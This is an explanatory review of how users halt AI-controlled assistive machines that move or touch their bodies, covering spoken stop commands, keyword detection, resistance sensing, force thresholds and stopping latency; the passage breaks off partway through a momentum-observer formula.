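# How users stop AI systems that physically move or touch their bodies: voice commands, resistance and other overrides

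## What are these machines, and what happens when a user tries to stop one?

Some machines work by moving or touching the person who uses them. For example, electrical pulses may close a hand around a door handle, a motorised brace may swing a paralysed leg forward, or a robot arm may carry a spoon to the mouth. In many of the newer systems, an AI model chooses or adjusts the movement, often from a spoken request and a camera image, so the user may not know exactly what the movement will be until it starts. An override is any action the user takes to interrupt or cancel what the machine is doing to their body, such as a spoken word, a push, a button press or a change of grip.

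### The machines

Electrical muscle stimulation (EMS) moves a limb by sending pulses through the skin that make the user's muscles contract. *Generative Muscle Stimulation* (Ho, Nith and colleagues, 2026) describes a full-body suit with 80 stimulation channels, worn with camera glasses. In one example, a traveller puzzled by a foreign window says "EMS", the wake word required before any command, and asks for help. A model that takes in both images and text infers how the window opens. Other software turns that into muscle instructions and checks them against the limits of human joints. The system reads out which muscles it is about to stimulate and waits for the user to agree. Then the fingers close on the handle, the wrist and shoulder turn it, and the elbow pulls. The paper also demonstrates the suit twisting a novice cyclist's heel out of a clip-in pedal.

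A much rougher prototype, MIT Media Lab's *Human Operator*, made the idea better known. It uses a vision-language model, accessed through Anthropic's Claude API, to control stimulation of the fingers and wrist. Students built it in 48 hours at a hackathon. *What if AI could move your hand?* (Min, 2026) reports demonstrations in which it guided people to wave, play piano notes and make an "OK" sign. The team's summary, *We gave AI a body*, lists five steps, none of which is a stop function: voice input, head-mounted camera, model plan, relay control and EMS output.

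Powered exoskeletons move the body from outside. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates the medical ones, which its *TPLC* database defines as motorised braces placed over paralysed or weakened legs. One example is Eve, which the French company Wandercraft makes for adults with spinal cord injury. The FDA cleared it on 3 August 2026 (*510(k) Premarket Notification*, 2026). Eve has 12 motors and balances itself, so the wearer needs no crutches. The Kessler Foundation (2026), one of the trial sites, explains that only people who can operate Eve's remote control are eligible. According to Wandercraft's *A new way to move*, a trained companion must stay within arm's reach whenever the wearer walks, and must pass a physical test of keeping hold of the device if the wearer loses balance. If something goes wrong, the companion helps the wearer out.

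Robot arms that feed, dress, wash or scratch people do what a human carer would otherwise do. According to *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026), about 5 million people in the United States live with partial or total paralysis, and many people with reduced motor function depend on carers even to scratch an itch. The BRIDGE system in *Bidirectional Human-Robot Communication for Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses one arm with a scratching tool, a spoon and a washcloth in turn. Users can change the position, speed and force of its motion by talking to it. Other arms are more specialised, such as the one in *Dressing in Motion* (2026), which pulls a garment over a seated person's moving arm.

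Block, Christen and colleagues (2021, *The Six Hug Commandments*) designed HuggieBot 2.0, a hugging robot with two padded motorised arms and an inflated torso with a pressure sensor inside. One of its six design rules is that the robot must reliably detect and react to a user's wish to be let go, wherever the user's arms are. The rule addresses a fault in an earlier robot, which released users only after they found and pressed a sensor at one particular spot on its back.

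### Why a factory stop does not carry over

Factory safety mostly begins with keeping workers away from robots. The technical manual of OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, describes how fences, interlocked gates and light curtains separate workers from a robot that is running automatically. If someone enters the guarded space, the robot in most circumstances goes to a safe state without the person having to notice or signal anything.

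*Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a review of safety constraints, describes collaborative robots as engineered for open spaces where contact with workers may occur. According to OSHA, designers must still keep the force of contact below the level that causes injury. They are also to prevent or avoid contact with the face, temples and throat, whereas a feeding robot has to move toward the user's face to deliver each bite.

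A separate standard, ISO 13482, covers non-medical personal care robots and allows close interaction, including contact, according to ISO's guidance (2019). Slides on the website of NIST, the US standards institute, quote the standard's distinction between "restraint type" assistants, which are fastened to a person during use, and "restraint-free" ones, which are not. The distinction matters because someone with a working arm can pull it away from a robot's washcloth, but a user strapped into an exoskeleton can't get out quickly.

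A person's presence can't serve as the warning signal here, as it does in a factory, because the user is in contact with the machine the whole time it is working properly. Protection depends instead on the limits the designers set in advance and on the override. *Dressing in Motion*, for instance, sets a safety threshold of 120 newtons on the force at the robot's tool, roughly the weight of 12 kilograms. A limit like that may guard against injury, but a person can have good reason to want the sleeve to stop long before the force reaches it.

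The user may also need the moving body part to stop the machine. A stop button in the right hand is a poor idea if the machine is contracting that hand's muscles. A dressing robot occupies the arm the user might push it away with, and a spoon occupies the mouth they might use to say "stop". Eve moves the wearer's legs and leaves both hands free, which suits a hand-held remote, but many intended users of feeding and scratching arms have little hand movement. The disability that makes the machine useful can also rule out the obvious way of stopping it.

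### From noticing to halt

Suppose the scratching arm drifts towards a sore patch of skin. The user has to notice, decide that this calls for a halt, and act, by speaking or pulling away or pressing something. The machine then has to detect that signal among everything else the user says and does. Its controller has to command a halt, and the moving parts have to come to rest. The total time is the sum of the six:

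total time = noticing + deciding + acting + detecting + commanding + coming to rest

This sum treats the steps as strictly sequential. They can overlap a little, since a detector can start processing a word before the speaker has finished it, but the sum is still a good guide to how the total time is divided among the steps.

Engineers usually report a narrower measure, stopping latency, which is the time from the user's stop signal to the end of the machine's motion. It excludes the time the user takes to notice a problem and decide to stop the machine. For a spoken command, it also depends on whether timing starts at the beginning or the end of the word. In BRIDGE, a speech service sends the user's words to the robot only after the user has finished speaking, and the arm pauses after that, so it keeps moving throughout a long complaint. *VoiceGuard* (Xiao and Cossovich, 2026) describes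 a wheelchair-mounted arm that uses an on-device detector for stop commands and a large language model for ordinary requests, so a stop command need not wait for the model to interpret a sentence.

Delay matters because the machine keeps moving until it halts. The overrun distance is how far it travels between the start of the unwanted motion and the halt, which is at most its top speed multiplied by the total time. Wang and colleagues capped the speed of their robot arm at 0.1 metres per second. At that speed, the arm can travel up to 10 centimetres for each second of delay, and a spoon 5 centimetres from the lips reaches them in half a second. Slowing the machine down gives the person more time to react but makes the meal take longer.

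Making the machine respond faster helps little if the user's reaction takes up most of the time needed to stop it. Suppose the user needs 1.2 seconds to notice, decide and act, and the machine then needs 0.2 seconds to respond. Halving the machine's response time would cut the total only from 1.4 seconds to 1.3. Warning the user earlier about the movement, as the EMS suit does when it reads out its plan, might help more.

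A slow step only delays the halt, but a failed step prevents it, so the override can't work more often than its least reliable step. If five of the six steps each succeed 99 times in 100 and the sixth succeeds 70 times in 100, the override works at most 70 times in 100, and about 67 if the failures are independent. Which step is least reliable depends on the person as well as the machine. It may be detection for someone with a quiet or slurred voice, and noticing for someone with reduced feeling in the limb.

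### Misses and false alarms

Detection can fail in two ways. In a miss, the machine does not recognise a real attempt to stop it. In a false alarm, the machine stops when the user did not want it to. The same terms apply to people, who can fail to act on a real danger or stop a machine that was doing nothing wrong.

Reducing one of the two errors tends to increase the other, because most detectors compare a measurement with a threshold. HuggieBot 2.0 opens its arms if, among other signs, the user pushes back against them with a torque above 20 newton-metres at the shoulder or elbow joint, about what a four-kilogram weight would exert half a metre from the joint. Doubling that threshold would mean fewer hugs ended because somebody shifted their weight, but a frail user might be unable to push hard enough to get out. Cutting it to 8 newton-metres would let the frail user out easily, but the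 robot's shoulder joints keep closing until they meet 10 newton-metres of resistance, so an ordinary embrace could trigger a release.

No force threshold can eliminate both missed stops and false alarms, because deliberate and accidental pushes overlap in strength. Within that overlap, changing the threshold reduces one error only by increasing the other. Disability can widen the overlap. *Force-Modulated Visual Policy for Robot-Assisted Dressing with Arm Motions* (2025) lists tremors, spasticity and shifts of posture among the unpredictable arm movements that a dressing robot must cope with, and any of these could produce force readings similar to those from an attempt to get free. Reducing both errors at once requires a signal that differs more sharply between a person who wants to stop and a person who does not.

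The feeding robot in *WAFFLE* (2025) uses sensors on a pair of glasses to estimate whether the user is ready for another bite, and it advances or halts according to an adjustable threshold. Some users opened their mouths in anticipation as the food approached, and that movement stopped the robot just short of them. The designers fixed this by making the robot finish its approach once it came within 5 centimetres of the mouth, but a user who changes their mind in those last 5 centimetres needs some other way to stop the food.

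The harm from a false alarm depends on how the machine responds. A spoon that pauses delays the user only briefly, but an exoskeleton that stops mid-step could make the wearer lose their balance.

### Stop, pause, release and resume

People use "stop" to mean several things. Strictly, a stop ends the current action, and the machine does nothing more until it gets a new instruction. A pause halts the motion but keeps the task waiting, and a resume continues it. A release removes the machine's grip or force on the body. The EMS suit has separate spoken commands for "pause", "stop" and "resume", and it also treats movement against the stimulation as a cancellation.

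The difference between stopping and releasing is clearest in a hug. HuggieBot's joints are hard to push open while the motors have power, so if the robot froze, the user would still be inside its arms. It has to move to let go. With EMS, stopping the pulses releases the user almost immediately because the muscle soon relaxes, although a relaxed hand may drop what it was holding. With an exoskeleton, release can be the danger, because a wearer whose legs cannot bear weight may fall if every joint goes slack. On one model described in an FDA (2025) summary, a power failure locks the knees and frees the hips.

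Machines differ in what allows them to resume after a stop. OSHA describes a monitored stop for factory robots in which the motors keep their power and work may restart automatically once sensors confirm that no worker is in the space. A machine that is holding or pressing on its user cannot wait for the user to leave, so it needs some other sign that continuing is acceptable. In BRIDGE, the robot arm pauses when the user speaks, a language model interprets the remark, and the arm then resumes by itself along the revised path. If the user says something vague, such as "This doesn't feel good", the system leaves the planned motion unchanged and asks what the user would like. Wang and colleagues also built a comparison version without spoken replies, which paused after an unclear remark and then resumed exactly what it had been doing.

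## How does a spoken stop command halt the machine?

There are two main ways to turn a spoken "stop" into an instruction to the motors. The first handles "stop" like any other request. The user says a wake word, a speech recogniser transcribes what follows, and a language model works out what the robot should do. The second uses a keyword spotter, a small detector that runs all the time and listens only for a few fixed words, to signal the motor controller directly. The keyword spotter is faster and can work without an internet connection, but it also picks up every "stop" that people in the room say to each other.

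### Stopping through a language model

Padmanabha, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *VoicePilot*, added a language model to Obi, a commercial feeding robot with a light arm, a spoon and four bowls. Obi normally comes with two buttons. In their final version, a user who wants to halt the spoon by voice sets off this sequence:

1. The user says "Hey Obi". A wake-word detector recognises the phrase and the system beeps.
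2. The user says "stop", and the system records it.
3. Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, turns the recording into text.
4. The system adds the text to a long written prompt, which describes the robot, the food in each bowl and the available functions, and sends everything to the language model GPT-3.5 Turbo.
5. The model writes a line of Python code that calls a function named obi.stop().
6. The system runs that line, which permanently ends whatever movement code was running.

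A separate function suspends the movement so that the user can resume it later, and the model has to choose between the two.

Processing a spoken command takes time. *Towards an LLM-Based Speech Interface for Robot-Assisted Feeding* (Yuan, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) reports that an earlier version of the system, shown at a public event, took a few seconds to respond to commands, and some visitors repeated themselves because they couldn't tell whether the robot had heard them. The later version says "Got it, processing" while the user waits. That is reasonable when someone has asked for blueberries, but much less useful when they want the spoon to stop, because the arm keeps moving in the meantime.

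Some participants also started talking before the beep, and the system lost their first words. One transcript reads "down the sides of the yogurt bowl", which is most of a request to scrape the bowl. A language model can often fill in the rest of a sentence like that, but if the recording misses the single word "stop", there is nothing left to interpret. People in a hurry are probably the most likely to speak before the beep.

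Padmanabha and colleagues tested the system with 11 non-disabled people aged 72 to 91. The assigned tasks covered speed, scoop size, scraping and sequences of bites, but not stopping the robot. Participants then had a seven-minute meal during which they could say what they liked. Their median rating for the statement "I felt in control when using the robot" was 7 out of 7, but the researchers report no success rate or latency for stopping.

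If the connection to the recogniser or the language model fails, no code comes back and nothing calls the stop function. In the published design, the arm would continue its current movement. The design guidelines call for a clear error message when the system can't process a command, but the message wouldn't stop the arm. The model can also respond incorrectly. Only 6 of the 11 participants got the robot to feed them "quickly" at the first attempt, and one complained that it handled a request differently from the time before. In these cases, the user has to rely on the light arm, a spoon that detaches in a collision, fixed paths and a capped speed.

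### Stopping without the model

Xiao and Cossovich designed VoiceGuard, their wheelchair-mounted arm, so that a stop would not depend on the network or the model. An open-source detector, openWakeWord, runs on a laptop and continuously checks incoming sound for "stop" and "pause". When it detects either word, it signals the arm controller, the program that sends movement commands to the joints, and the controller halts the arm. The user doesn't need to say a wake phrase first.

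Ordinary requests go through more steps. The phrase "Hey Rudi" opens an audio connection to Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which turns the request into a structured form with fields such as target and destination. A rule-based program then checks the form and confirms that no interruption is active, so a new request can't start the arm while a stop is in force. After these checks, a separate AI model trained on that task moves the arm.

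If the network fails, VoiceGuard can't take new requests, but the user can still stop the arm. The user may need to, because the model that steers the arm runs on a local graphics card and could continue a movement already under way. The stop also works if Gemini misunderstands a request or the steering model sends the cup to the wrong place, because it doesn't use either model.

The stop still depends on the microphone, the laptop and the arm controller. If the microphone comes unplugged or the detector crashes, the user may find out only when they say "stop" and the arm keeps moving. Engineers often guard against such failures with a watchdog, a timer that halts the machine if it stops receiving a signal that the detector is running, but Xiao and Cossovich do not describe one.

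In their test, the arm halted on all 20 stop commands, with a median latency of 210 milliseconds from the end of the word to the last joint movement. At 0.1 metres per second, the top speed in BRIDGE, an arm would travel about 2 centimetres in that time. If "stop" takes 0.4 seconds to say, the arm would travel about 6 centimetres from the start of the word, plus the distance it covers while the user reacts. The paper does not give the longest latency, which users would most want to know.

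### What 20 stops out of 20 can prove

Suppose a detector catches each "stop" with probability *p*, and each attempt is independent of the others. The chance of catching 20 in a row is then *p*²⁰. A detector that catches only 86% of stops would still manage a perfect 20 about one time in twenty. Statisticians use that one-in-twenty point to set an upper limit on the miss rate:

highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

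Twenty trials without a missed stop are compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%, or roughly one stop in seven (one-sided 95% bound). The real rate may be far lower, but showing with the same confidence that it is below 1% would take 299 stops in a row without a miss.

Even that would apply only to the test conditions, in which lab members ran trained routines at a fixed tray. The team had not yet tested the arm with wheelchair users, though such a study was under ethics review. The paper also gives no rate of false alarms, and a detector that fired at almost any sound would also score 20 out of 20. By a similar calculation, a tester needs about three hours of ordinary sound without a false alarm to show with 95% confidence that a detector raises fewer than one an hour.

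### Changing the movement instead of ending it

BRIDGE, the arm that scratches, feeds and washes users, also relies on a language model, GPT-4.1, but the arm pauses before the system consults the model. If the model never replied, the arm would apparently stay paused, which is safer than continuing to move. But the arm would keep moving if the Microsoft service that transcribes speech failed, because the transcribed remark triggers the pause.

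Wang and colleagues tested BRIDGE with 18 people aged 74 to 90 in three tasks. Participants directed a scratching tool from near the wrist to a marked spot on the upper forearm, sped up a deliberately slow spoon of applesauce, and adjusted how hard a washcloth pressed on the forearm. A plain "go slower" halves the speed, and the prompt includes an instruction to keep any single change to about a factor of three. The commands worked, getting the tool to the marked spot and making the spoon three to four times faster.

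On average, the arm began its changed movement 1.7 seconds after a remark ended. The language model took 1.3 seconds of that, and planning the new path took 0.4. The arm had already paused by then, so the 1.7 seconds is not its stopping time. The study did not measure how quickly the arm paused or whether it reliably stopped in response to "stop".

The prompt tells the model to set a stop flag only if the user explicitly says "stop", and to treat "stop here" as a request about position. That makes sense for scratching, where "stop here" probably means "scratch this spot", but someone in pain could use the same words to mean "go no further". The prompt also lists "I'm sore" among the remarks the model should ignore if they are unlikely to be meant for the robot. If a user says this while the washcloth is rubbing a tender patch, the robot might pause briefly and then resume rubbing.

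In a comparison condition of the washing task, the robot paused when people spoke and then carried on as before. Participants still tended to report that they had achieved their aim, and their ratings did not differ significantly from those for the version that changed the force. People can evidently believe a command has worked when it hasn't, at least when the change is hard to feel. A halt is easier to notice than a small change in pressure, but a high rating for feeling in control, like the one Obi received, still can't replace a test of the stop.

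### What people mean by "stop"

The instruction in BRIDGE's prompt about "stop here" reflects a real ambiguity. *SCOUT* (2024) describes a collection of 278 dialogues in which people gave spoken directions to a distant robot exploring a building. In these Wizard-of-Oz experiments, hidden staff interpreted the instructions and drove the robot, while participants believed it was autonomous. *Making Sense of Stop* (2021) sorts 132 uses of "stop" from this collection by when people said it and what they seemed to want.

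In 71 of the 132 cases, the person used "stop" while the robot was carrying out an instruction. Usually the person wanted to end the movement and do something else, often after spotting something interesting on the map or in a photograph. In 12 of the 71, the person followed "stop" with a correction, such as a new direction. In another 38 cases, "stop" was part of the original instruction and specified where to halt, as in "stop at wall". Nine came up while the person and the robot were clarifying an instruction, for example when the robot asked how far to go and the person answered "until I tell you to stop". In the remaining 14 cases, the robot had already finished moving.

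These counts are rough because the analysts had to infer intentions from the transcripts, but halting was at least a sensible first response in all 71 cases. They support the rule that a machine that touches people should halt if it is moving when someone says "stop", and only then work out what the person meant. The meanings differ mainly in what the person wants next, which the machine can find out while holding still.

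The rule has exceptions, since a keyword spotter would halt a massage on "don't stop" and might cancel an instruction that merely contained the word "stop". These mistakes are annoying but usually do little harm. The SCOUT dialogues also leave out two difficulties of physical assistance, because the robot was far from the person directing it and participants weren't talking to a carer at the same time.

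### Noise

A keyword spotter detects specific words without transcribing speech. It repeatedly takes the last second or so of sound, measures the energy at different pitches, and calculates the probability that the sound contains one of those words. If the probability passes a threshold, the spotter registers a detection.

*Normalise or condition?* (Lin, Xue and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector meant to let a small drone, for work such as pruning trees, obey ten spoken words, including "stop". The detector is on board the drone because a radio link would delay a safety-critical command. It runs every 100 milliseconds and fires only if two successive results pass the threshold. That rule accounts for most of its delay of about 200 milliseconds, since the smallest version needs only about 3 milliseconds of computing at each step. Firing on a single result would be faster, but brief noises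 would cause more false alarms.

One experiment tested voice-command detectors against drone rotor noise, with the threshold set so that the noise alone caused one false alarm an hour. One of the better detectors caught 91% of commands when the voice had about three times the power of the noise, 85.5% when the two were equal, and about 60% when the noise had ten times the power of the voice. A feeding arm is far quieter than a drone, so a detector should catch more of its users' commands. But a detector that works well in a quiet room can still fail in noise. One trained only on clean speech recognised 98% of clean words but 61% when noise and voice were equal, and it mistook every sample of pure rotor noise for a command.

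Some of the detectors, including the one just described, also made more errors when the noise changed, because they estimate the background from the previous two seconds of sound. Their accuracy fell by 9 to 16 percentage points just after the rotors changed speed, until the estimate adjusted to the new noise. A similar detector on an assistive arm could become less accurate just when the user has a reason to say "stop", because an arm that suddenly speeds up also changes its own noise.

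An older experiment found that the type of noise matters as well as its volume. Birch, Griffiths and Morgan (2021), in *Environmental effects on reliability and accuracy of MFCC based voice recognition*, played workshop sounds over four spoken commands for a drilling robot. Their recogniser was right 93.5% of the time when machine noise was about 61 decibels or lower. In louder noise, up to 85 decibels, it was right 29% of the time, barely better than guessing among four words. Noise from the robot's own movement had no significant effect even at 66 decibels, probably because it contained less sound at the pitches of human speech than the workshop recording did.

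Reported hit rates also may not show which detections were late. *Toward Elastic Speech Inference* (2026), which tests a detector on continuous audio, counts a word as detected if the detector fires no later than half a second after the word ends. That delay is acceptable for waking a smart speaker, but a spoon already close to the user's lips could reach them in that time.

### Bystanders and the machine's own voice

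Other people's speech caused far more false alarms than noise did. When Lin and colleagues replayed recordings of a drone near a loudspeaker, their detectors fired roughly 25 to 50 times an hour on sounds such as footsteps and alarms, and more than 100 times an hour on speech. Training the detectors on more examples of irrelevant sounds and words roughly halved these rates. The speech recordings contained some of the command words, and the counts cover all ten commands, so a detector for "stop" alone should fire less often. Still, a detector that rarely fires when nobody is talking could stop the machine repeatedly during a conversation.

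Lin and colleagues conclude that the drone needs a wake word. The EMS suit has one, so its user must say "EMS stop". A wake word prevents many false alarms, but it takes time to say and adds another chance of failure. If the machine recognises the wake word 95% of the time and "stop" 95% of the time, it catches both in only about 90% of attempts. VoiceGuard requires a wake phrase for requests that start a movement but not for the word that ends it. This compromise seems better for a slow arm, but it would suit an exoskeleton less well because false alarms are more dangerous there.

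After a wake word starts the recording, the microphone can still pick up other voices. In one transcript from the Obi study, the participant's request for Cheerios comes after "No, no, you're all good. Go ahead", which is apparently from a conversation with the researchers.

Some designers add a filter to estimate whether a remark was meant for the device. *Not All Speech Is Intent* (2026) presents one that prioritizes suppressing false activations. Tested only on cases that an earlier system had got wrong, it accepted 70% of the genuine requests and blocked 40% of the unintended ones. That priority suits a voice assistant, because users can easily repeat a missed request. A filter for stop commands should instead prioritize accepting genuine commands, at least where a false halt is harmless.

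Users may also have to talk over the machine's own voice to interrupt it. Obi announces each scoop, BRIDGE answers remarks aloud, and the EMS suit reads out its plan. Echo cancellation software can subtract the machine's known output from the microphone signal. Shorter announcements would help too, and one Obi user asked for "just a little beep" instead of a spoken message. The studies of Obi, VoiceGuard and BRIDGE do not report how well recognition works while the machine is speaking.

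### Hurried, shouted and strained voices

Most tests of spoken commands use calm speakers. Domínguez-Vidal and Sanfeliu (2024), in *Voice Command Recognition for Explicit Intent Elicitation in Collaborative Object Transportation Tasks*, asked ten people whose first language was not English to read commands from a list in a quiet room, pausing several seconds after each. Even in these easy conditions, their detectors were right only 93% to 96% of the time, two to three percentage points below their scores on standard recordings.

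People may like voice control anyway. In a second experiment, 23 volunteers carried a metal bar through a maze together with a robot, and 86.9% preferred spoken directions to buttons on the bar, although the buttons had no noticeable delay and made no recognition errors. But these volunteers were choosing a route, and a mistake would have led to a detour, so their preference is weak evidence of what they would want if a mistake could hurt them.

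Hurried speech is harder to recognise. *PromptKWS* (2026) reports a miss rate of 7.7% for ordinary speech and 13% for rapid speech at the same false-alarm setting. The older detector used for comparison missed 18.7% and 26%. Even with the better detector, talking fast raised the miss rate by about two-thirds.

Shouting could make a stop command easier or harder to detect. A louder voice stands out better from the noise, but people change their pitch and stretch their vowels when they shout, and a detector trained on calm speech may not recognise the command. Lin and colleagues mixed ordinary recordings with rotor noise, so their speakers never raised their voices to be heard over it. Birch and colleagues report that their speakers "spoke authoritatively but did not shout".

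The Obi, VoiceGuard and BRIDGE studies did not test stop commands from people who were frightened, in pain, short of breath or speaking with a full mouth. People are likely to be in one of these states when they need an emergency stop, and the 210-millisecond figure may not hold then. Researchers could approximate some of these conditions without frightening anyone by asking people to shout the command, say it while exercising or say it with food in their mouths, and counting how often the system misses it in each condition.

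### Impaired speech

Dysarthria is a group of speech disorders in which damage to the nervous system weakens or disrupts control of the muscles used for speaking. Cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS) and stroke can cause it. These conditions can also limit use of the arms and hands, so many of the people who most need a feeding or scratching robot may have speech that its software cannot reliably recognize.

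Alsayegh and Masood (2025), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial systems on recordings of eight speakers with cerebral palsy or ALS. They measured the word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken. For mild dysarthria, the best systems had error rates of about 1% to 2%, close to their performance on typical speech. For severe dysarthria, every system's error rate exceeded 51%. The speakers wore head-mounted microphones, which give a cleaner signal than a microphone across the table.

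The language models among the eight systems did no better than conventional recognisers on severe dysarthria, although they might be expected to use context to fill in unclear words. OpenAI's models sometimes drifted into another language. Telling GPT-4o to transcribe word for word reduced the drift and cut its error rate on severely dysarthric speech from 60.1% to 52.9%, still more than one error for every two words. Newer models may do better, but a team building a stop function would need to test them on speakers with severe dysarthria, because an average over all speakers would hide a high error rate in this group.

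A word error rate doesn't translate directly into a miss rate for "stop". Alsayegh and Masood tested phrases, in which the surrounding words can help a recogniser, but a lone "stop" has no such context. However, a keyword spotter has an easier task than a transcriber because it only has to tell one word apart from everything else. *Differentiable and Severity-invariant Discrete Tokens for Dysarthric Speech Recognition* (2026) uses recordings of isolated words from 16 speakers with dysarthria, which are suitable for measuring single-word recognition.

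A detector could also learn from the person who will use it. Birch and colleagues had each speaker record every command ten times, then compared new commands with that speaker's own recordings. This can work with nonstandard pronunciation, as long as the word sounds consistent and different from the user's other speech. They did not test the method on people with dysarthria, and it would be less reliable for someone whose voice changes with fatigue or as a disease progresses. That user needs a way to stop the machine without speech, such as a switch or a body signal.

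## How does the machine detect that the user is resisting it?

Someone who cannot speak clearly, or who has a spoon in their mouth, may still be able to push the machine away. Pushing back needs no wake word or internet connection, and people do it without instruction, sometimes by reflex. But the machine has to infer the objection from movement or force. It can compare the movement it commanded with the movement that occurred, check whether a torque, motor current or pressure has crossed a threshold, or use a mathematical model of its own body to calculate how much force is coming from outside.

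The detection method affects how strong the user has to be. A machine that measures force can detect a push even if it moves nothing, but one that compares movements can detect resistance only if the user stops or reverses the motion.

### Comparing the commanded movement with the actual one

The quick-stop in muscle stimulation dates back to at least 2015. *Affordance++* (Lopes, Jonell and Baudisch, 2015) describes a system that moves people's arms and hands to show them how to use unfamiliar objects. When the wearer picks up a can of spray paint, for example, the stimulation makes them shake it. Eight cameras track the hand and the object. The wearer can end the movement by resisting or by taking their hand out of an invisible zone around the object.

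The designers kept the stimulation weak so that people could choose whether to follow it. All 12 participants in their study worked out how to use six objects, including an avocado tool and a lamp that lights when tipped over. However, the study did not test the quick-stop. In one of its two tasks, an experimenter watched the participant's hand in place of the tracking cameras and triggered the stimulation manually.

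Ho and colleagues adopted the same quick-stop for their 2026 stimulation suit, which can produce a far wider range of movements. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 describes how to do the task, breaks it into limb movements, and then matches these to a list of movements that stimulation can produce. If the plan would turn the wrist further than it can go, fixed rules split the turn between the wrist and the elbow. Generating a plan took 23.6 seconds on average.

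Once the stimulation starts, motion sensors track the joint and a simple program compares its movement with the command. It follows three rules:

- If the joint moves in the commanded direction, the stimulation continues.
- If the joint moves in the opposite direction, the system treats this as a cancellation and ends the interaction.
- If the joint hardly moves for 3 seconds, the system halts that stimulation. It then either skips to the next movement or ends the interaction, depending on a setting the user has chosen.

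If the current is bending the user's elbow, the user can resist by tensing the triceps, the muscle that straightens the arm. If the triceps pulls harder than the stimulated muscle, the arm straightens and the system cancels. If the two muscles pull equally hard, the arm stays still and the current keeps flowing for 3 seconds. If the triceps pulls less hard, the arm keeps bending, but more slowly, and the system continues as if the user were cooperating.

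Bracing is a natural response to an unexpected pull, so the second case could be common. Three seconds is about 14 times the 210 milliseconds that VoiceGuard typically needed to halt its arm after a spoken command. The system may also continue after the halt. With the "partial" setting, it skips the blocked movement and goes on to the next, so a user who has held their wrist still might then feel the current in their shoulder. After each group of movements, the system also photographs the result and asks the language model what to do next, and it can repeat a step up to five times. If bracing kept a pill bottle shut, the photograph of the closed bottle could lead the model to try again.

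The system probably waits 3 seconds because its motion sensors can't distinguish a stiff lid from a user who is holding still on purpose. Ho and colleagues note that stimulation often lacks the force to open a pill bottle completely, so users have to add their own. A system that stopped at once would end many attempts that the user wanted to continue.

A collision looks like a refusal for a similar reason. If the moving hand hits the window frame and bounces back, its movement no longer matches the command, and the system cancels. This mistake is fairly harmless, since someone who has just banged their hand may well want to stop. Fatigue could have the same effect. If a stimulated biceps tires and the forearm sinks, the arm moves against the command without the user doing anything.

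Ho and colleagues describe these rules but do not report how often the quick-stop works or how long it takes. In their user study, they examined how people respond to wrong movements, not how well the system detects resistance.

### A separate process for "EMS stop"

A user who can't overpower the stimulation can still say "EMS stop". Ho and colleagues run the software that handles the user's commands as a separate process, independently of the software that plans and delivers the movements. The planning software often has to wait for a language model to reply over the internet, and if a single program did everything in order, a stop command might have to wait too. With separate processes, the command software can keep working even if the planning software freezes.

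Even with this separation, the spoken stop fails if the command software doesn't recognise both "EMS" and "stop", or if its instruction doesn't reach the stimulator. The paper also lists moving against the stimulation among the controls that this process keeps available, so a crash in it could disable both the spoken stop and the quick-stop.

### Setting a threshold on torque, current or pressure

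When somebody pushes against a robot arm, its motors usually have to work harder to stay on course and draw more current, which the machine can measure. *Robot Collisions* (Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer, 2017) reviews detectors that look for sudden changes in motor current, and others that compare the commanded torque with the torque expected when nothing is touching the arm. Thresholds for these detectors are hard to choose because the torque varies a lot during normal movement. A detector that looks for sudden changes may miss a frail person who leans on the arm slowly.

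Torque sensors in the arm joints of HuggieBot 2.0, the hugging robot, trigger its release at 20 newton-metres. The force this takes depends on how far from the joint the user pushes. At an illustrative distance of 0.4 metres:

force = torque ÷ distance = 20 ÷ 0.4 = 50 newtons

That is roughly the weight of 5 kilograms. At 0.2 metres the user would need 100 newtons, and a push that isn't at right angles to the arm has to be stronger. But the hug may already load a shoulder joint with about 10 newton-metres, so the user would have to add only another 10 newton-metres, which takes a push of 25 newtons at 0.4 metres.

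The user can also make the robot let go by loosening their own embrace, which takes almost no strength. An air chamber on the robot's back senses the pressure of the user's arms. The robot detects the start of the hug when the pressure rises 50 kilopascals above its resting level, and lets go when the pressure falls back to 10 kilopascals above that level.

This works only if the user hugged the robot. If their arms are at their sides, the pressure may never rise, so the robot can't detect a fall in pressure. The chamber also can't sense contact at the robot's shoulders, where its seams are. A user with their hands there would have to lean back hard enough to trigger the torque release.

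Block and colleagues tested the robot with 32 people aged 21 to 60. Each person had eight hugs, one for each combination of three features being on or off: starting the hug when a camera detected the person approaching, adjusting the arms to the person's size, and letting go in response to pressure or torque. When this last feature, called haptic release, was off, the robot let go one second after its arms had closed.

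After each hug, participants rated how safe, natural, enjoyable, intelligent and friendly the robot seemed. All of these ratings except safety improved when the robot adjusted to the person's size. Haptic release had no statistically significant effect on any of them, despite small trends in its favour. Even so, 17 of the 32 participants said they preferred haptic release, and some complained that the timed hugs were too short.

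The timed robot let go early, so the experiment compared choosing when to leave with having to leave too soon. It couldn't measure how much people value being able to escape a robot that would otherwise hold on. The robot completed more than 850 hugs during the study, and participants used both the pressure and torque releases. That total counts successful hugs rather than attempts to get free, so it doesn't show how often the robot missed an attempt.

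### Calculating the outside force

A robot arm needs torque to lift and accelerate itself even when nobody is touching it, so a model-based detector subtracts that torque. It uses the arm's weight, pose and motor torque to predict how the arm should move. Any difference between the predicted and actual movement must come from something outside the arm or from an error in the model.

The best-known version, the momentum observer, compares the arm's actual momentum with the momentum the model predicts. Haddadin and colleagues report that several commercial robot arms use methods of this kind. The observer calculates:

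r = K(p − ∫(τ + Cᵀq̇ − g + r)dt − p₀)

The integral runs over time *t*, from when the observer starts until the present. The other symbols are:

- *r*, the residual, is the estimated outside torque on each joint.
- *q* is the set of joint angles, and *q̇* is the set of joint speeds.
- *p* is the arm's momentum, M(q)q̇. The inertia matrix M(q) describes how hard the joints are to accelerate in the current pose.
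- *p₀* is the momentum when the observer starts.
- *τ* is the motor torque on each joint, minus friction.
- *C* is a matrix describing the forces that the joints exert on one another as they move. Cᵀ is the same matrix with its rows and columns swapped.
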